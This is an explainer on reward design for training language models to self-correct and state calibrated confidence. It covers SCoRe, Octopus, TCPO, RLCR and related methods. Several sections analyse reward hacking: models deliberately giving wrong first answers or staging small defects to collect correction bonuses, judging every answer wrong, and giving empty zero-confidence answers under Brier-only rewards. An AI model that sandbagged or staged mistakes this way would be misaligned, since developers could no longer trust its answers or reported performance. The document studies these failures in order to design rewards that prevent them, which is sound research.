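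Useful corrections are also rare at the start of training, so reinforcement learning has little to strengthen. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model that answers questions about images. Even with a prompt that encouraged correction during training, fewer than 1% of outputs turned a wrong answer into a right one. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, accuracy after correction stayed almost identical to accuracy before it throughout training.

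### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe first makes repetition unprofitable and then pays extra for improvement. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the correctness of the first and second answers, each 1 or 0. Stage I maximises the average of

*r*₂ − *β*₂ × KL(first answers, starting model's first answers)

The KL term is the penalty for drift described earlier, but here it applies to the first answer and is unusually strong. Kumar and colleagues set *β*₂ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty, which they keep on both answers. The model can't easily increase its reward by improving its first answers, so it has to improve its reviews. Stage II therefore starts with a model that still changes its answers when it reviews them.

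Stage II drops the special penalty and rewards both answers. The second answer also earns a correction bonus, so its reward becomes

*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With *α* set to 10, the second attempt gets a reward of 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, 0 for leaving an error in place, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Once the model has given its first answer, *r*₁ is fixed, so the bonus does not change which second answer would be best. What it changes is how attempts with different first answers compare. SCoRe's algorithm scores each attempt against the average of the other attempts at the same problem, much as GRPO does but without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes four attempts:

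| First and second answers | Second reward without bonus | Compared with the others | Second reward with bonus | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | +0.33 | 1 | −3.00 |
| Right, right | 1 | +0.33 | 1 | −3.00 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | +0.33 | 11 | +10.33 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −4.33 |

Without the bonus, training encourages repeating a right answer and correcting a wrong one equally. Repetition is more common, so the model mainly learns to repeat. With the bonus, the one real correction dominates the update. Repeating a right answer is penalized in this group, but changing it to a wrong one would be penalized far more.

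The bonus affects only the second answer's tokens. The first answer's tokens receive credit only for that answer's correctness, which reduces the model's incentive to get the first answer wrong, a danger the next section examines. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing part of the second answer's reward back to the first answer, with *α* set to 1, and the model again collapsed into repetition.

### How much of the gain comes from review

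For mathematics, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval, a different set. They compared SCoRe with Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise and rewrite its answer without any training.

| Test and method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
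|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, no training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the model's review lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounts for 14.4 points of the improvement, while fixing more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2.

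A user of the untrained model would do better to stop at its first answer, so 52.6% is a fairer baseline than 41.4%. SCoRe gained 11.8 points over the 52.6% baseline, 7.4 from better first answers and 4.4 from review. The gain from review is unlikely to be luck, since the model fixed 29 answers and broke 7. On HumanEval, first answers got slightly worse, and the whole improvement came from review.

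A harder comparison is with a model trained only to give good first answers. Kumar and colleagues included one in their ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time:

| Version, tested on MATH | First answer right | Second answer right | Change on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| First answer trained alone | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
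| Without the correction bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Without freshly generated first answers | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

In the ablation, training the first answer alone produced the best first answers, at 61.8%, but review then lowered accuracy to 59.4%. SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher than those first answers, or 13 problems out of 500. Chance could produce that difference, and SCoRe needs two outputs to achieve it. Training on first answers alone, with no practice at reviewing, also achieved more than half of the 15.6-point headline gain by cutting the loss on review from 11.2 points to 2.4.

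Each part of SCoRe seems to help, though most of the differences are small for a test of this size. Removing the correction bonus lowered final accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing Stage I lowered it by 3. The gain from review almost disappeared when the model did not train on freshly generated first answers, as we would expect from distribution shift.

A second answer takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more independent solutions and take a majority vote. Voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, having the model review each one, and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. This is better evidence for training a model to review its answers than the single-answer comparison, because both approaches used 32 solutions, counting the second answers.

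Accuracy rose slightly with further reviews after the second answer, then levelled off. On the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy on MATH from 16.8% to 23.0%, and review added only one more percentage point.

### Later tests and variants

The effect on first answers varies between models. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, re-implemented SCoRe on two open-weight models and compared it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct first answer. They averaged first-answer accuracy over nine tests and three training runs:

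| Model | Before training | SCoRe | First answer rewarded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.0% | 32.9% | 37.0% |

On Qwen, practising review may have slightly improved the first answers. On Gemma, SCoRe scored about four points lower than simpler training would have, and its results varied widely between runs. Training lasted 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 in the original mathematics experiment, so longer runs might have changed the result. Both SCoRe models still tended to abandon right answers when challenged, which a later section covers.

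Ding and colleagues addressed the shortage of useful corrections with Octopus, a method in which the model writes two complete answers in one output, separated by a marker. Octopus takes eight such outputs and pairs every first answer with every second answer, which gives 64 pairs. If at least one first answer is wrong and at least one second answer is right, the pairs include a successful correction. The method then picks 16 pairs, balanced between good and bad outcomes. In a recombined pair, the second answer was not written in response to the first, so the model may be learning to solve the problem from scratch more than to find a particular mistake.

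Octopus also controls which tokens earn credit. In the first stage, only tokens in the second half earn it. In the second stage, tokens in the first half earn it too, but only when both halves are right or both are wrong, so a successful correction never rewards the wrong answer before it. Octopus raised average accuracy over seven image-question tests from 62.2% to 71.7%, compared with 70.7% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method and 67.4% for Octopus without the recombined examples.

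*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the diagnosis of an error instead of the new answer. During normal training on mathematics, the method stores wrong solutions to problems that the model solves between a third and two-thirds of the time. Every five steps, it shows the model some of these solutions, and the model explains what went wrong and tries again. If the new answer is right, only the tokens of the explanation are rewarded. Average accuracy on five tests was 2.3 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. Prompting the untrained models to check themselves added 0.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger.

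However, the ScRPO prompt labels the model's earlier solution as wrong, so the model gets no practice at deciding whether an answer needs changing, the source of most of SCoRe's improvement on MATH. The test results also include only one accuracy for each method, so they do not show whether review itself improved.

Newer models may gain less from such training. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trained models to correct individual steps while still writing a solution. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points for the older DeepSeekMath-7B but by only 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. The paper suggests that recent models already correct themselves more often before this training.

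### From mathematics to factual answers

SCoRe's experiments used mathematics problems with reference answers and programming problems with tests. The results show fewer wrong solutions, but this alone does not show less factual hallucination, because a model can check arithmetic more easily than it can check a fact such as a person's birthday.

The reward also works poorly for factual questions. It has no separate score for abstaining, so replacing an invented date with "I don't know" scores 0, the same as repeating the invented date. If SCoRe used the three-valued score from *TruthRL*, with −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention, the same bonus would add 10 points for that retraction. Kumar and colleagues did not test this and used only right-or-wrong rewards.

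*SC-Captioner* (2025), which applies a similar design to image descriptions, comes closer to the question. It also uses a KL penalty to protect the first description. It breaks the first and second descriptions into elements and bases the reward on how well the changes between them match a reference description. It can therefore reward removing one false detail, which a single right-or-wrong score for the whole description could not do.

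Ding and colleagues tested Octopus on HallusionBench, which measures whether models make false claims about images. Octopus scored 64.2%, up from 58.8% before training. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 63.7%, so nearly all of that improvement was possible without teaching the model to correct itself.

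## How a bonus for correction can reward a bad first answer

A correction bonus depends on the difference between the scores of a model's first and second answers. The model can increase that difference by improving its second answer or by getting its first answer wrong. Whether training rewards a wrong first answer depends on the size of the bonus and on which answer's tokens get the credit.

### What a deliberate failure can earn

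As before, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the size of the bonus. The total reward for both answers is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − *α*)*r*₁ + (1 + *α*)*r*₂

When *α* is above 1, the first answer has a negative weight.

| First and second answers | Total reward | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
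| Wrong, right | 1 + *α* | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 − *α* | 0.5 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.5, two right answers earn the most and a correction comes second, which is what a developer wants. With a bonus of 2, a correction earns more than two right answers.

Suppose *α* is 2 and an honest model gets 60% of its first answers and 64.4% of its second answers right, as SCoRe did on MATH. Its average reward is −0.6 + 3 × 0.644 = 1.332. A model that always gets the first answer wrong but still gets 64.4% of its second answers right averages 3 × 0.644 = 1.932. Even if failing first made its second answers worse, it would average more than the honest model as long as more than 44.4% of them were right. With *α* at 10, that threshold would be 15.3%.

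Penalizing errors can make this worse. If the birthday question is scored with *TruthRL*'s three values (+1, 0 or −1) and *α* is 2, giving the true date twice earns 2. Answering "I don't know" and then giving the true date earns 3, while inventing a date and then giving the true one earns 4. Inventing a date first scores highest because the penalty leaves the most room for improvement.

### How SCoRe avoids the incentive

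All of this assumes that the algorithm credits the whole total to the first answer's tokens. SCoRe credits them only with *r*₁, which Kumar and colleagues describe in an appendix as a discount factor of 0. The discount factor, *d*, sets how much of a later reward flows back to earlier outputs. In general, the first answer's credit is

(1 − *dα*)*r*₁ + *d*(1 + *α*)*r*₂

so failing first can pay only if *d* × *α* is above 1. With *d* at 0, even a bonus of 10 gives the first answer no reason to fail.

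The formula also helps explain why the variant that passed reward back to the first answer led to repetition rather than deliberate failure. With *d* at 0.8 and *α* at 1, *r*₁ had a weight of 0.2, so a correct first answer still increased the total reward slightly. With SCoRe's usual *α* of 10, the weight would have been −7.

The appendix is the best available evidence on this point. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of SCoRe for *PAG* because the official code was not public. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also describes SCoRe as using a discount factor of 0.

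### A model that learned to fail first

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *MM-ReCoder* what can happen when the whole sequence shares the credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a chart from a picture. A program runs the code and returns either the resulting picture or an error message, and the model then revises its code. Because this feedback is outside information, the revisions are not self-corrections as defined earlier, but the incentive works the same way.

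In these tests, a rule-based grader compared the text, colours, chart type and layout with those of the original. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the reward for each pair of answers was

*R*₂ + *wR*₁ + *b* (if *R*₂ is higher than *R*₁)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are scores from 0 to 1, *w* is the weight on the first answer, and *b* is a bonus for any improvement, however small. The table gives the scores out of 100:

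| Weight *w* | Bonus *b* | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 77.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 3.2% | 45.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 1.4% | 5.1% |

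With a bonus of 0.1 and no reward for the first answer, the first score fell from 81.8 to 66.7. More than a third of the first programs failed to run, compared with 8% without the bonus. The gain on revision grew from 2.1 points to 17.6, but the final charts scored only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus, so measuring only the gain would greatly overstate the improvement. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model deliberately produced very poor first charts to collect the bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing the same exploit in their own code.

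The way GRPO scales rewards helps explain why such a small bonus was enough. Suppose eight attempts end in equally good charts and only one earns the bonus. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.5. Larger bonuses did not lower the first scores any further, but a bonus of 0.5 reduced the final score to 77.7, presumably because the bonus then outweighed differences in quality.

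The exploit may also have been easy to find, because the model had already practised following a weaker chart with a better one. Before reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 7,000 examples in which the second chart scored at least 0.02 higher than the first.

Giving the first answer a weight of 0.5 raised its score to 85.0, but the model then repeated its code in 55.6% of cases. It did so in 46.9% of cases even without a bonus, so the weight on the first answer explains only part of the repetition. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the model's initial weakness at revising. When changing working code lowers the score on average, the model scores better by repeating the code.

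A low repetition rate does not mean that review is useful, either. With a weight of 1, the model repeated its code only 5.1% of the time, but it improved 1.4% of the charts and made another 1.4% worse.

### Why a slightly worse first answer can still pay

A weight of 0.5 on the first answer keeps a terrible first chart from raising the total reward, but a first chart slightly below the model's best can still raise it. Suppose the model's best chart scores 0.85. If both charts score 0.85, the total is 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.275. If the first scores only 0.84 and the second 0.85, the model loses 0.005 but gains the 0.1 bonus for correction, for a total of 1.37.

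A model can increase its total reward by putting a defect in its first answer and then correcting it, as long as the defect is smaller than *b*/*w*, which is 0.2 here. The smallest defect earns the most reward, because the bonus is the same for any improvement. Raising the weight to 1 only lowers the limit to 0.1.

A bonus proportional to the improvement would not have this problem. With the same two numbers, the first score would have a net weight of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so every defect in the first answer would lower the total reward. Scores of only 1 or 0 also avoid the problem, because the smallest possible defect is then a whole wrong answer, which loses 0.5 to gain 0.1. Long factual answers, however, usually get graded scores, so a model could leave one true claim out of its first answer, add it on review and collect a yes-or-no bonus.

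The chart model did not learn this trick, since its revisions improved only 2.2% of charts. Once it usually repeated its code, few of its attempts would have shown that a small defect in the first answer increased the reward. A training run may never reach the policy that the algebra shows has the highest reward.

Cho and colleagues provide another example. They trained small models to write and revise Python programs, with a reward of

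(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + 0.5*r*₁ = *r*₂ − 0.5*r*₁

and credited it to both answers. The first answer has a negative weight, yet the accuracy of the first answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, and that of the second answers from 10.2% to 54.2%. Much of the rise was probably recovered ability. The original model had scored 43.8% with three worked examples in its prompt, before a preparatory round of fine-tuning.

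In the original model, 93% of wrong second programs were nearly identical to the first, so learning to write better second programs would have improved the first ones too. When Cho and colleagues removed the 0.5*r*₁ term, training often increased the difference between the two scores by lowering the first. This exploit therefore depends partly on whether the model can make its two answers differ. Training that discourages repetition, as SCoRe's first stage does, can also make it easier for the model to learn to fail deliberately on the first answer.

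### Rewarding progress from the start

Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is a more principled remedy. It assigns each state of a task a number, called its potential, and adds each change in potential to the learner's reward. Intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the total added depends only on where the learner starts and finishes. A learner that moves backwards and then recovers therefore gets no extra reward. *ProCredit* (2026) uses this idea to reward progress by models that carry out tasks over many steps.

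Let the potential be 0 before the first answer and *α* times the score of the latest answer after that. The second answer then earns *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁), which is exactly the correction bonus. But the first answer should also earn *α**r*₁ for moving the potential up from 0, and the correction bonus leaves this payment out. With it included, the total becomes

*r*₁ + *αr*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = *r*₁ + (1 + *α*)*r*₂

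In the earlier example with *α* at 2, the honest model now earns 2.532, while the model that always fails first still earns 1.932. Failing first now lowers the reward by 0.6 points instead of raising it by 0.6.

Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential ends at the same value whatever the learner does. Here it ends at *αr*₂, which depends on the final answer, so the shaping is not completely neutral. The extra reward gives more weight to the final answer, but it never gives the first answer a negative weight.

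The drawback is that corrections lose their advantage. Two right answers earn 2 + *α*, and a correction earns 1 + *α*. A developer wants this order, but SCoRe uses its bonus to make rare corrections stand out from common repetitions. If both answers share the credit, the pattern with the highest reward is again to repeat a right answer, and the model may stop learning to revise.

*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) takes a related approach for longer exchanges. If a bonus rewards every rise in score without penalizing falls, a model can collect it repeatedly by alternating between right and wrong answers. TCPO rewards a new answer only if it scores higher than the best earlier one, and counts the first answer's score as a gain from 0. It also rewards keeping a right answer and penalizes replacing it with a wrong one.

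Liao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how many of 500 MATH problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. Their grader also gave the model feedback between turns.

| Basis of the reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One reward for the whole sequence | 56.6% |
| Score of each answer | 59.0% |
| Change from the previous answer | 59.8% |
| Comparison with the best earlier answer | 62.2% |
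| Full TCPO, which also credits steps that pay off later | 65.2% |

This test counts a right answer on any turn as a success, so we can't tell from the table whether first answers got worse. But successful attempts took slightly fewer turns on average with the full method than when each answer was rewarded for its score (1.59 against 1.71), which would be surprising if the model were getting first answers wrong on purpose.

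### Other remedies and what they cost

Cho and colleagues describe SCoRe's strong KL penalty on the first answer as a guard against the model deliberately getting it wrong. But that penalty ends before the correction bonus begins, so from then on the protection comes mainly from crediting each answer separately.

A KL penalty alone would have to be very strong to keep first answers from getting much worse. Suppose the total reward for both answers is credited to the first, *α* is 2, and the second answer's accuracy does not depend on the first. If a model starts with 60% of its first answers right, the best policy under a penalty coefficient of 0.25, the larger of the two SCoRe uses, gets only about 3% right. Keeping first-answer accuracy at 50% would require a coefficient of about 2.5. A penalty that strong would also limit honest learning. With an ordinary reward of 1 for a right first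 answer, the best policy would get only 69% right.

The penalty can also destabilize small models. When Cho and colleagues applied it to their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward fell to 0. They suggest that holding the first answer in place also held the second in place, because the second nearly copied the first. The penalty caused no collapse after they fine-tuned the model to give different second answers.

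Tang and colleagues removed the incentive by having the model write one first program and then eight revisions of it, with GRPO comparing only the revisions. The whole group shares the first program, and its tokens get no credit, so the model can't increase its reward by making that program worse. The model improved 14.4% of charts and made 8.4% worse, but the final score was 82.6, below the 83.9 from ordinary training without a bonus.

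A second stage, which trained both answers on the final score alone, raised the final score to 86.0, the best in the comparison. When Tang and colleagues reversed the order of the stages, revision barely improved charts that already rendered, and the model repeated its code in 46.7% of cases. Adding a first-answer weight of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.1 to the second stage increased repetition to 81.1%. The method also needs a lot of computing power. For the final model, the two stages took 61 and 73 hours on 128 high-end processors, with another 32 running a model grader.

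Crediting each answer separately, as in SCoRe, is simpler and allows a large bonus. But the first answer's tokens then get no credit for helping the review, even though setting out the steps clearly may make a solution easier to correct.

A developer could also leave the bonus out. Jiang and colleagues, who give separate credit for each turn, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Final accuracy was 64.7% without the bonus and 64.4% with it. It reached 65.2% only when they also scaled the rewards for answering and checking separately. Tang and colleagues also got their best result without a bonus. But SCoRe's final accuracy fell by 1.8 points without one, so the bonus may matter less when another part of the method prevents repetition.

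### Needless checks and staged mistakes

Rewards for reviewing can also encourage a model to review its answers just for show. The model might double-check answers that need no checking, or make a deliberate mistake in order to correct it.

Jiang and colleagues observed a version of the first problem. Their model answers a question, judges whether its answer is right, and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. Each right answer and each accurate judgement earns 1 point. In one test, they also used the reward for the second answer to train the judgement. Judging a right answer wrong then lost the point for accuracy but allowed a second attempt that could earn it back. Judging a wrong answer wrong earned the point for accuracy and also allowed a second attempt. The model ended up judging every answer wrong. Training the judgement only on its own accuracy prevented this.

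*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends another remedy, which is to reward good habits only when the answer is correct. In a training run it describes, separate rewards for certain behaviours kept the total reward rising while accuracy fell. The book argues that changing the weights of these rewards only moves the problem elsewhere. The book's remedy would remove the reward for empty checks on a wrong answer, but staged mistakes would still earn it because they end in a right answer.

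The same problem can arise in the reasoning before a first answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) divides this reasoning at each candidate answer. It rewards text that leads to a correct candidate and penalizes text that leads to a wrong one, so a model is penalized if it leaves a correct candidate and later returns to it. But the text before the first candidate is neither rewarded nor penalized, so a model could avoid that penalty by deliberately making its mistake there.

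A staged mistake in a first answer lowers first-answer accuracy, which a developer can measure. One in hidden reasoning does not.

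## Rewarding the model for judging its first answer honestly

A correction bonus rewards a model for improving its answer. A developer can instead reward the model for judging its first answer accurately, whether or not the answer changes. This suits factual questions, where a model may know it is unsure of a date but have no better one to offer. The risk is that the model learns to give first answers it knows are wrong, because those are the easiest to judge accurately.

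Researchers have tried rewarding a model for stating its confidence in an answer, judging an argument against the answer, and reporting in writing where the answer fell short.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a model answers the birthday question with "03-07" and adds that it is 30% confident. To reward that number, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average score for stating the true one. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking forecasts:

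(*q* − *a*)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence, and *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second penalizes uncertainty, and no choice of *q* can reduce it. A model that is right 30% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 30% confidence and 0.57 if it states 90%.

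The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain difference between *q* and *a*, the same model would minimize it by stating a confidence of 0.

### Why the Brier score needs a point for correctness

A model can also lower its Brier score by changing its answer. The second term is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model with a 60% chance of getting the date right loses 0.24 on average if it gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly. If it answers "99-99" with a confidence of 0, it loses nothing and scores as well as a model that gives the true date with full confidence.

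Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model can learn this exploit during training. They took a model that reinforcement learning had already made more accurate and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration became perfect.

Their own method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), adds one point for a right answer:

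*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², where *p* is the probability that its answer is right. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and then stating how likely that is.

The balance between the two parts is delicate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards give a model a reason to fail on purpose. A Brier term with a weight of 1 is the heaviest that one point for correctness can offset. The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under several rewards, including one that uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule:

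| Reward | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| RLCR | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness with double Brier weight | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

With the Brier weight doubled, a model that has less than a 50% chance of being right gets more reward for giving a deliberately wrong answer. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%, and no fixed reward for correctness removes the problem entirely, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

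RLCR also changes how much the reward increases when a model improves. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in each case. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong, though the accuracy of RLCR-trained models in experiments suggests that this does little harm.

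Tan and colleagues connect such rewards to the abstention thresholds described earlier. RLCR is equivalent to scoring one answer under every threshold at once, with more weight on the lower ones. A stated confidence of 60% counts as answering under all thresholds below 60% and abstaining under all those above. The developer therefore does not have to choose a single threshold before training.

### What RLCR changed

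Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question normally requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence.

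They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering factual recall, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

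| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Ranking score | Other tests: right | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness alone, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

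The model trained for correctness alone gave a confidence of 90–100% for almost every HotpotQA answer. RLCR made the stated confidence informative without a large loss of accuracy, and it did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the answers.

RLCR did not produce fewer wrong answers on HotpotQA, where its error rate was 37.9%, compared with 37.0% for the simpler reward. Whether RLCR still counts as reducing hallucination depends on what the user sees. A wrong date shown with a stated confidence of 20% is not presented as fact, but it would be if an application showed only the date.

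The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long. A model trained with a reward for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31 when a prompt required it to answer and state its confidence. An abstention reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, rather than how to judge its confidence across the full range.

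The method also worked on other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, where calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. The average calibration error on unfamiliar questions, 0.21, is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 written analyses before using RLCR. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Because it was trained on mathematics, the model often put an unrelated number in the answer field after finding the right answer in its reasoning. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

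### When models learned to fail

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards and measured its accuracy on modified HotpotQA questions of different difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
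| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The algebra predicts a larger drop on hard questions, because the model gains most by failing where it was unlikely to succeed. Calibration scores alone would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

The same reward had very different effects on other datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, also a mathematics set, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues likewise found that the logarithmic score made accuracy collapse in a simple prediction game but lowered it only to 59.5% on HotpotQA. As with the correction bonus, the model does not always learn the exploit during training,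 so a run without a collapse does not prove that the reward is safe.

Some of the models in Tan and colleagues' experiments gave up by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user might welcome as an honest abstention. Doubling the Brier weight effectively sets the threshold for answering at 50%, the same as *TruthRL*'s three-valued reward. But it also gives a deliberately false answer the same score as "Unknown", and on DeepMath the model gave up even on easy problems that it could otherwise solve more than half the time.

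Removing the incentive to fail does not always prevent a loss of accuracy. Tan and colleagues proved that one reward, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, gives the model no such incentive. It still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when only correctness was rewarded.

Other follow-ups change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that stating confidence in words has drawbacks, and proposes a readout that training can adjust directly.

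### Paying for a verdict on a counterargument

A model can state a reasonable level of confidence in its answer and still abandon that answer when someone disagrees. Abbasloo and Cheng train models for this situation using a method called Self-Disagreement. The model first answers a question. In a separate context, the same model then argues against that answer, even if the answer seems right. Finally, it returns to its original role, judges whether the counterargument's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. The model never sees the reference answer.

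A program compares each answer with the reference answer and calculates the reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right first answer | +1 |
| Right final answer | +1, or +2 if the first answer and the counterargument were both wrong |
| Right verdict on the counterargument | +0.4 |
| Right first answer, wrong final answer | −0.5 |
| Right counterargument, but wrong first and final answers | −0.5 |

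If the program can't read the first answer or the verdict, it replaces the total reward with −0.75. The counterargument is not rewarded, so the model has no direct incentive to make its objections easy to dismiss.

The model receives a reward of 2.4 for giving a right answer and defending it against a wrong counterargument, and 1.4 for accepting a correct counterargument to a wrong answer. It also receives 2.4 if its first answer and the counterargument are both wrong but it finds the right answer at the end.

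So a deliberately wrong first answer can at best match the reward for an honest success. The danger is greater for a model that often gives in to counterarguments. If it abandons a right first answer half the time, and its verdict matches its choice, starting with the right answer earns an average reward of 1.45. The model could then earn more by saving the right answer for the end, provided that the counterargument is also wrong. Training could reinforce this strategy because the first answer and the review share credit.

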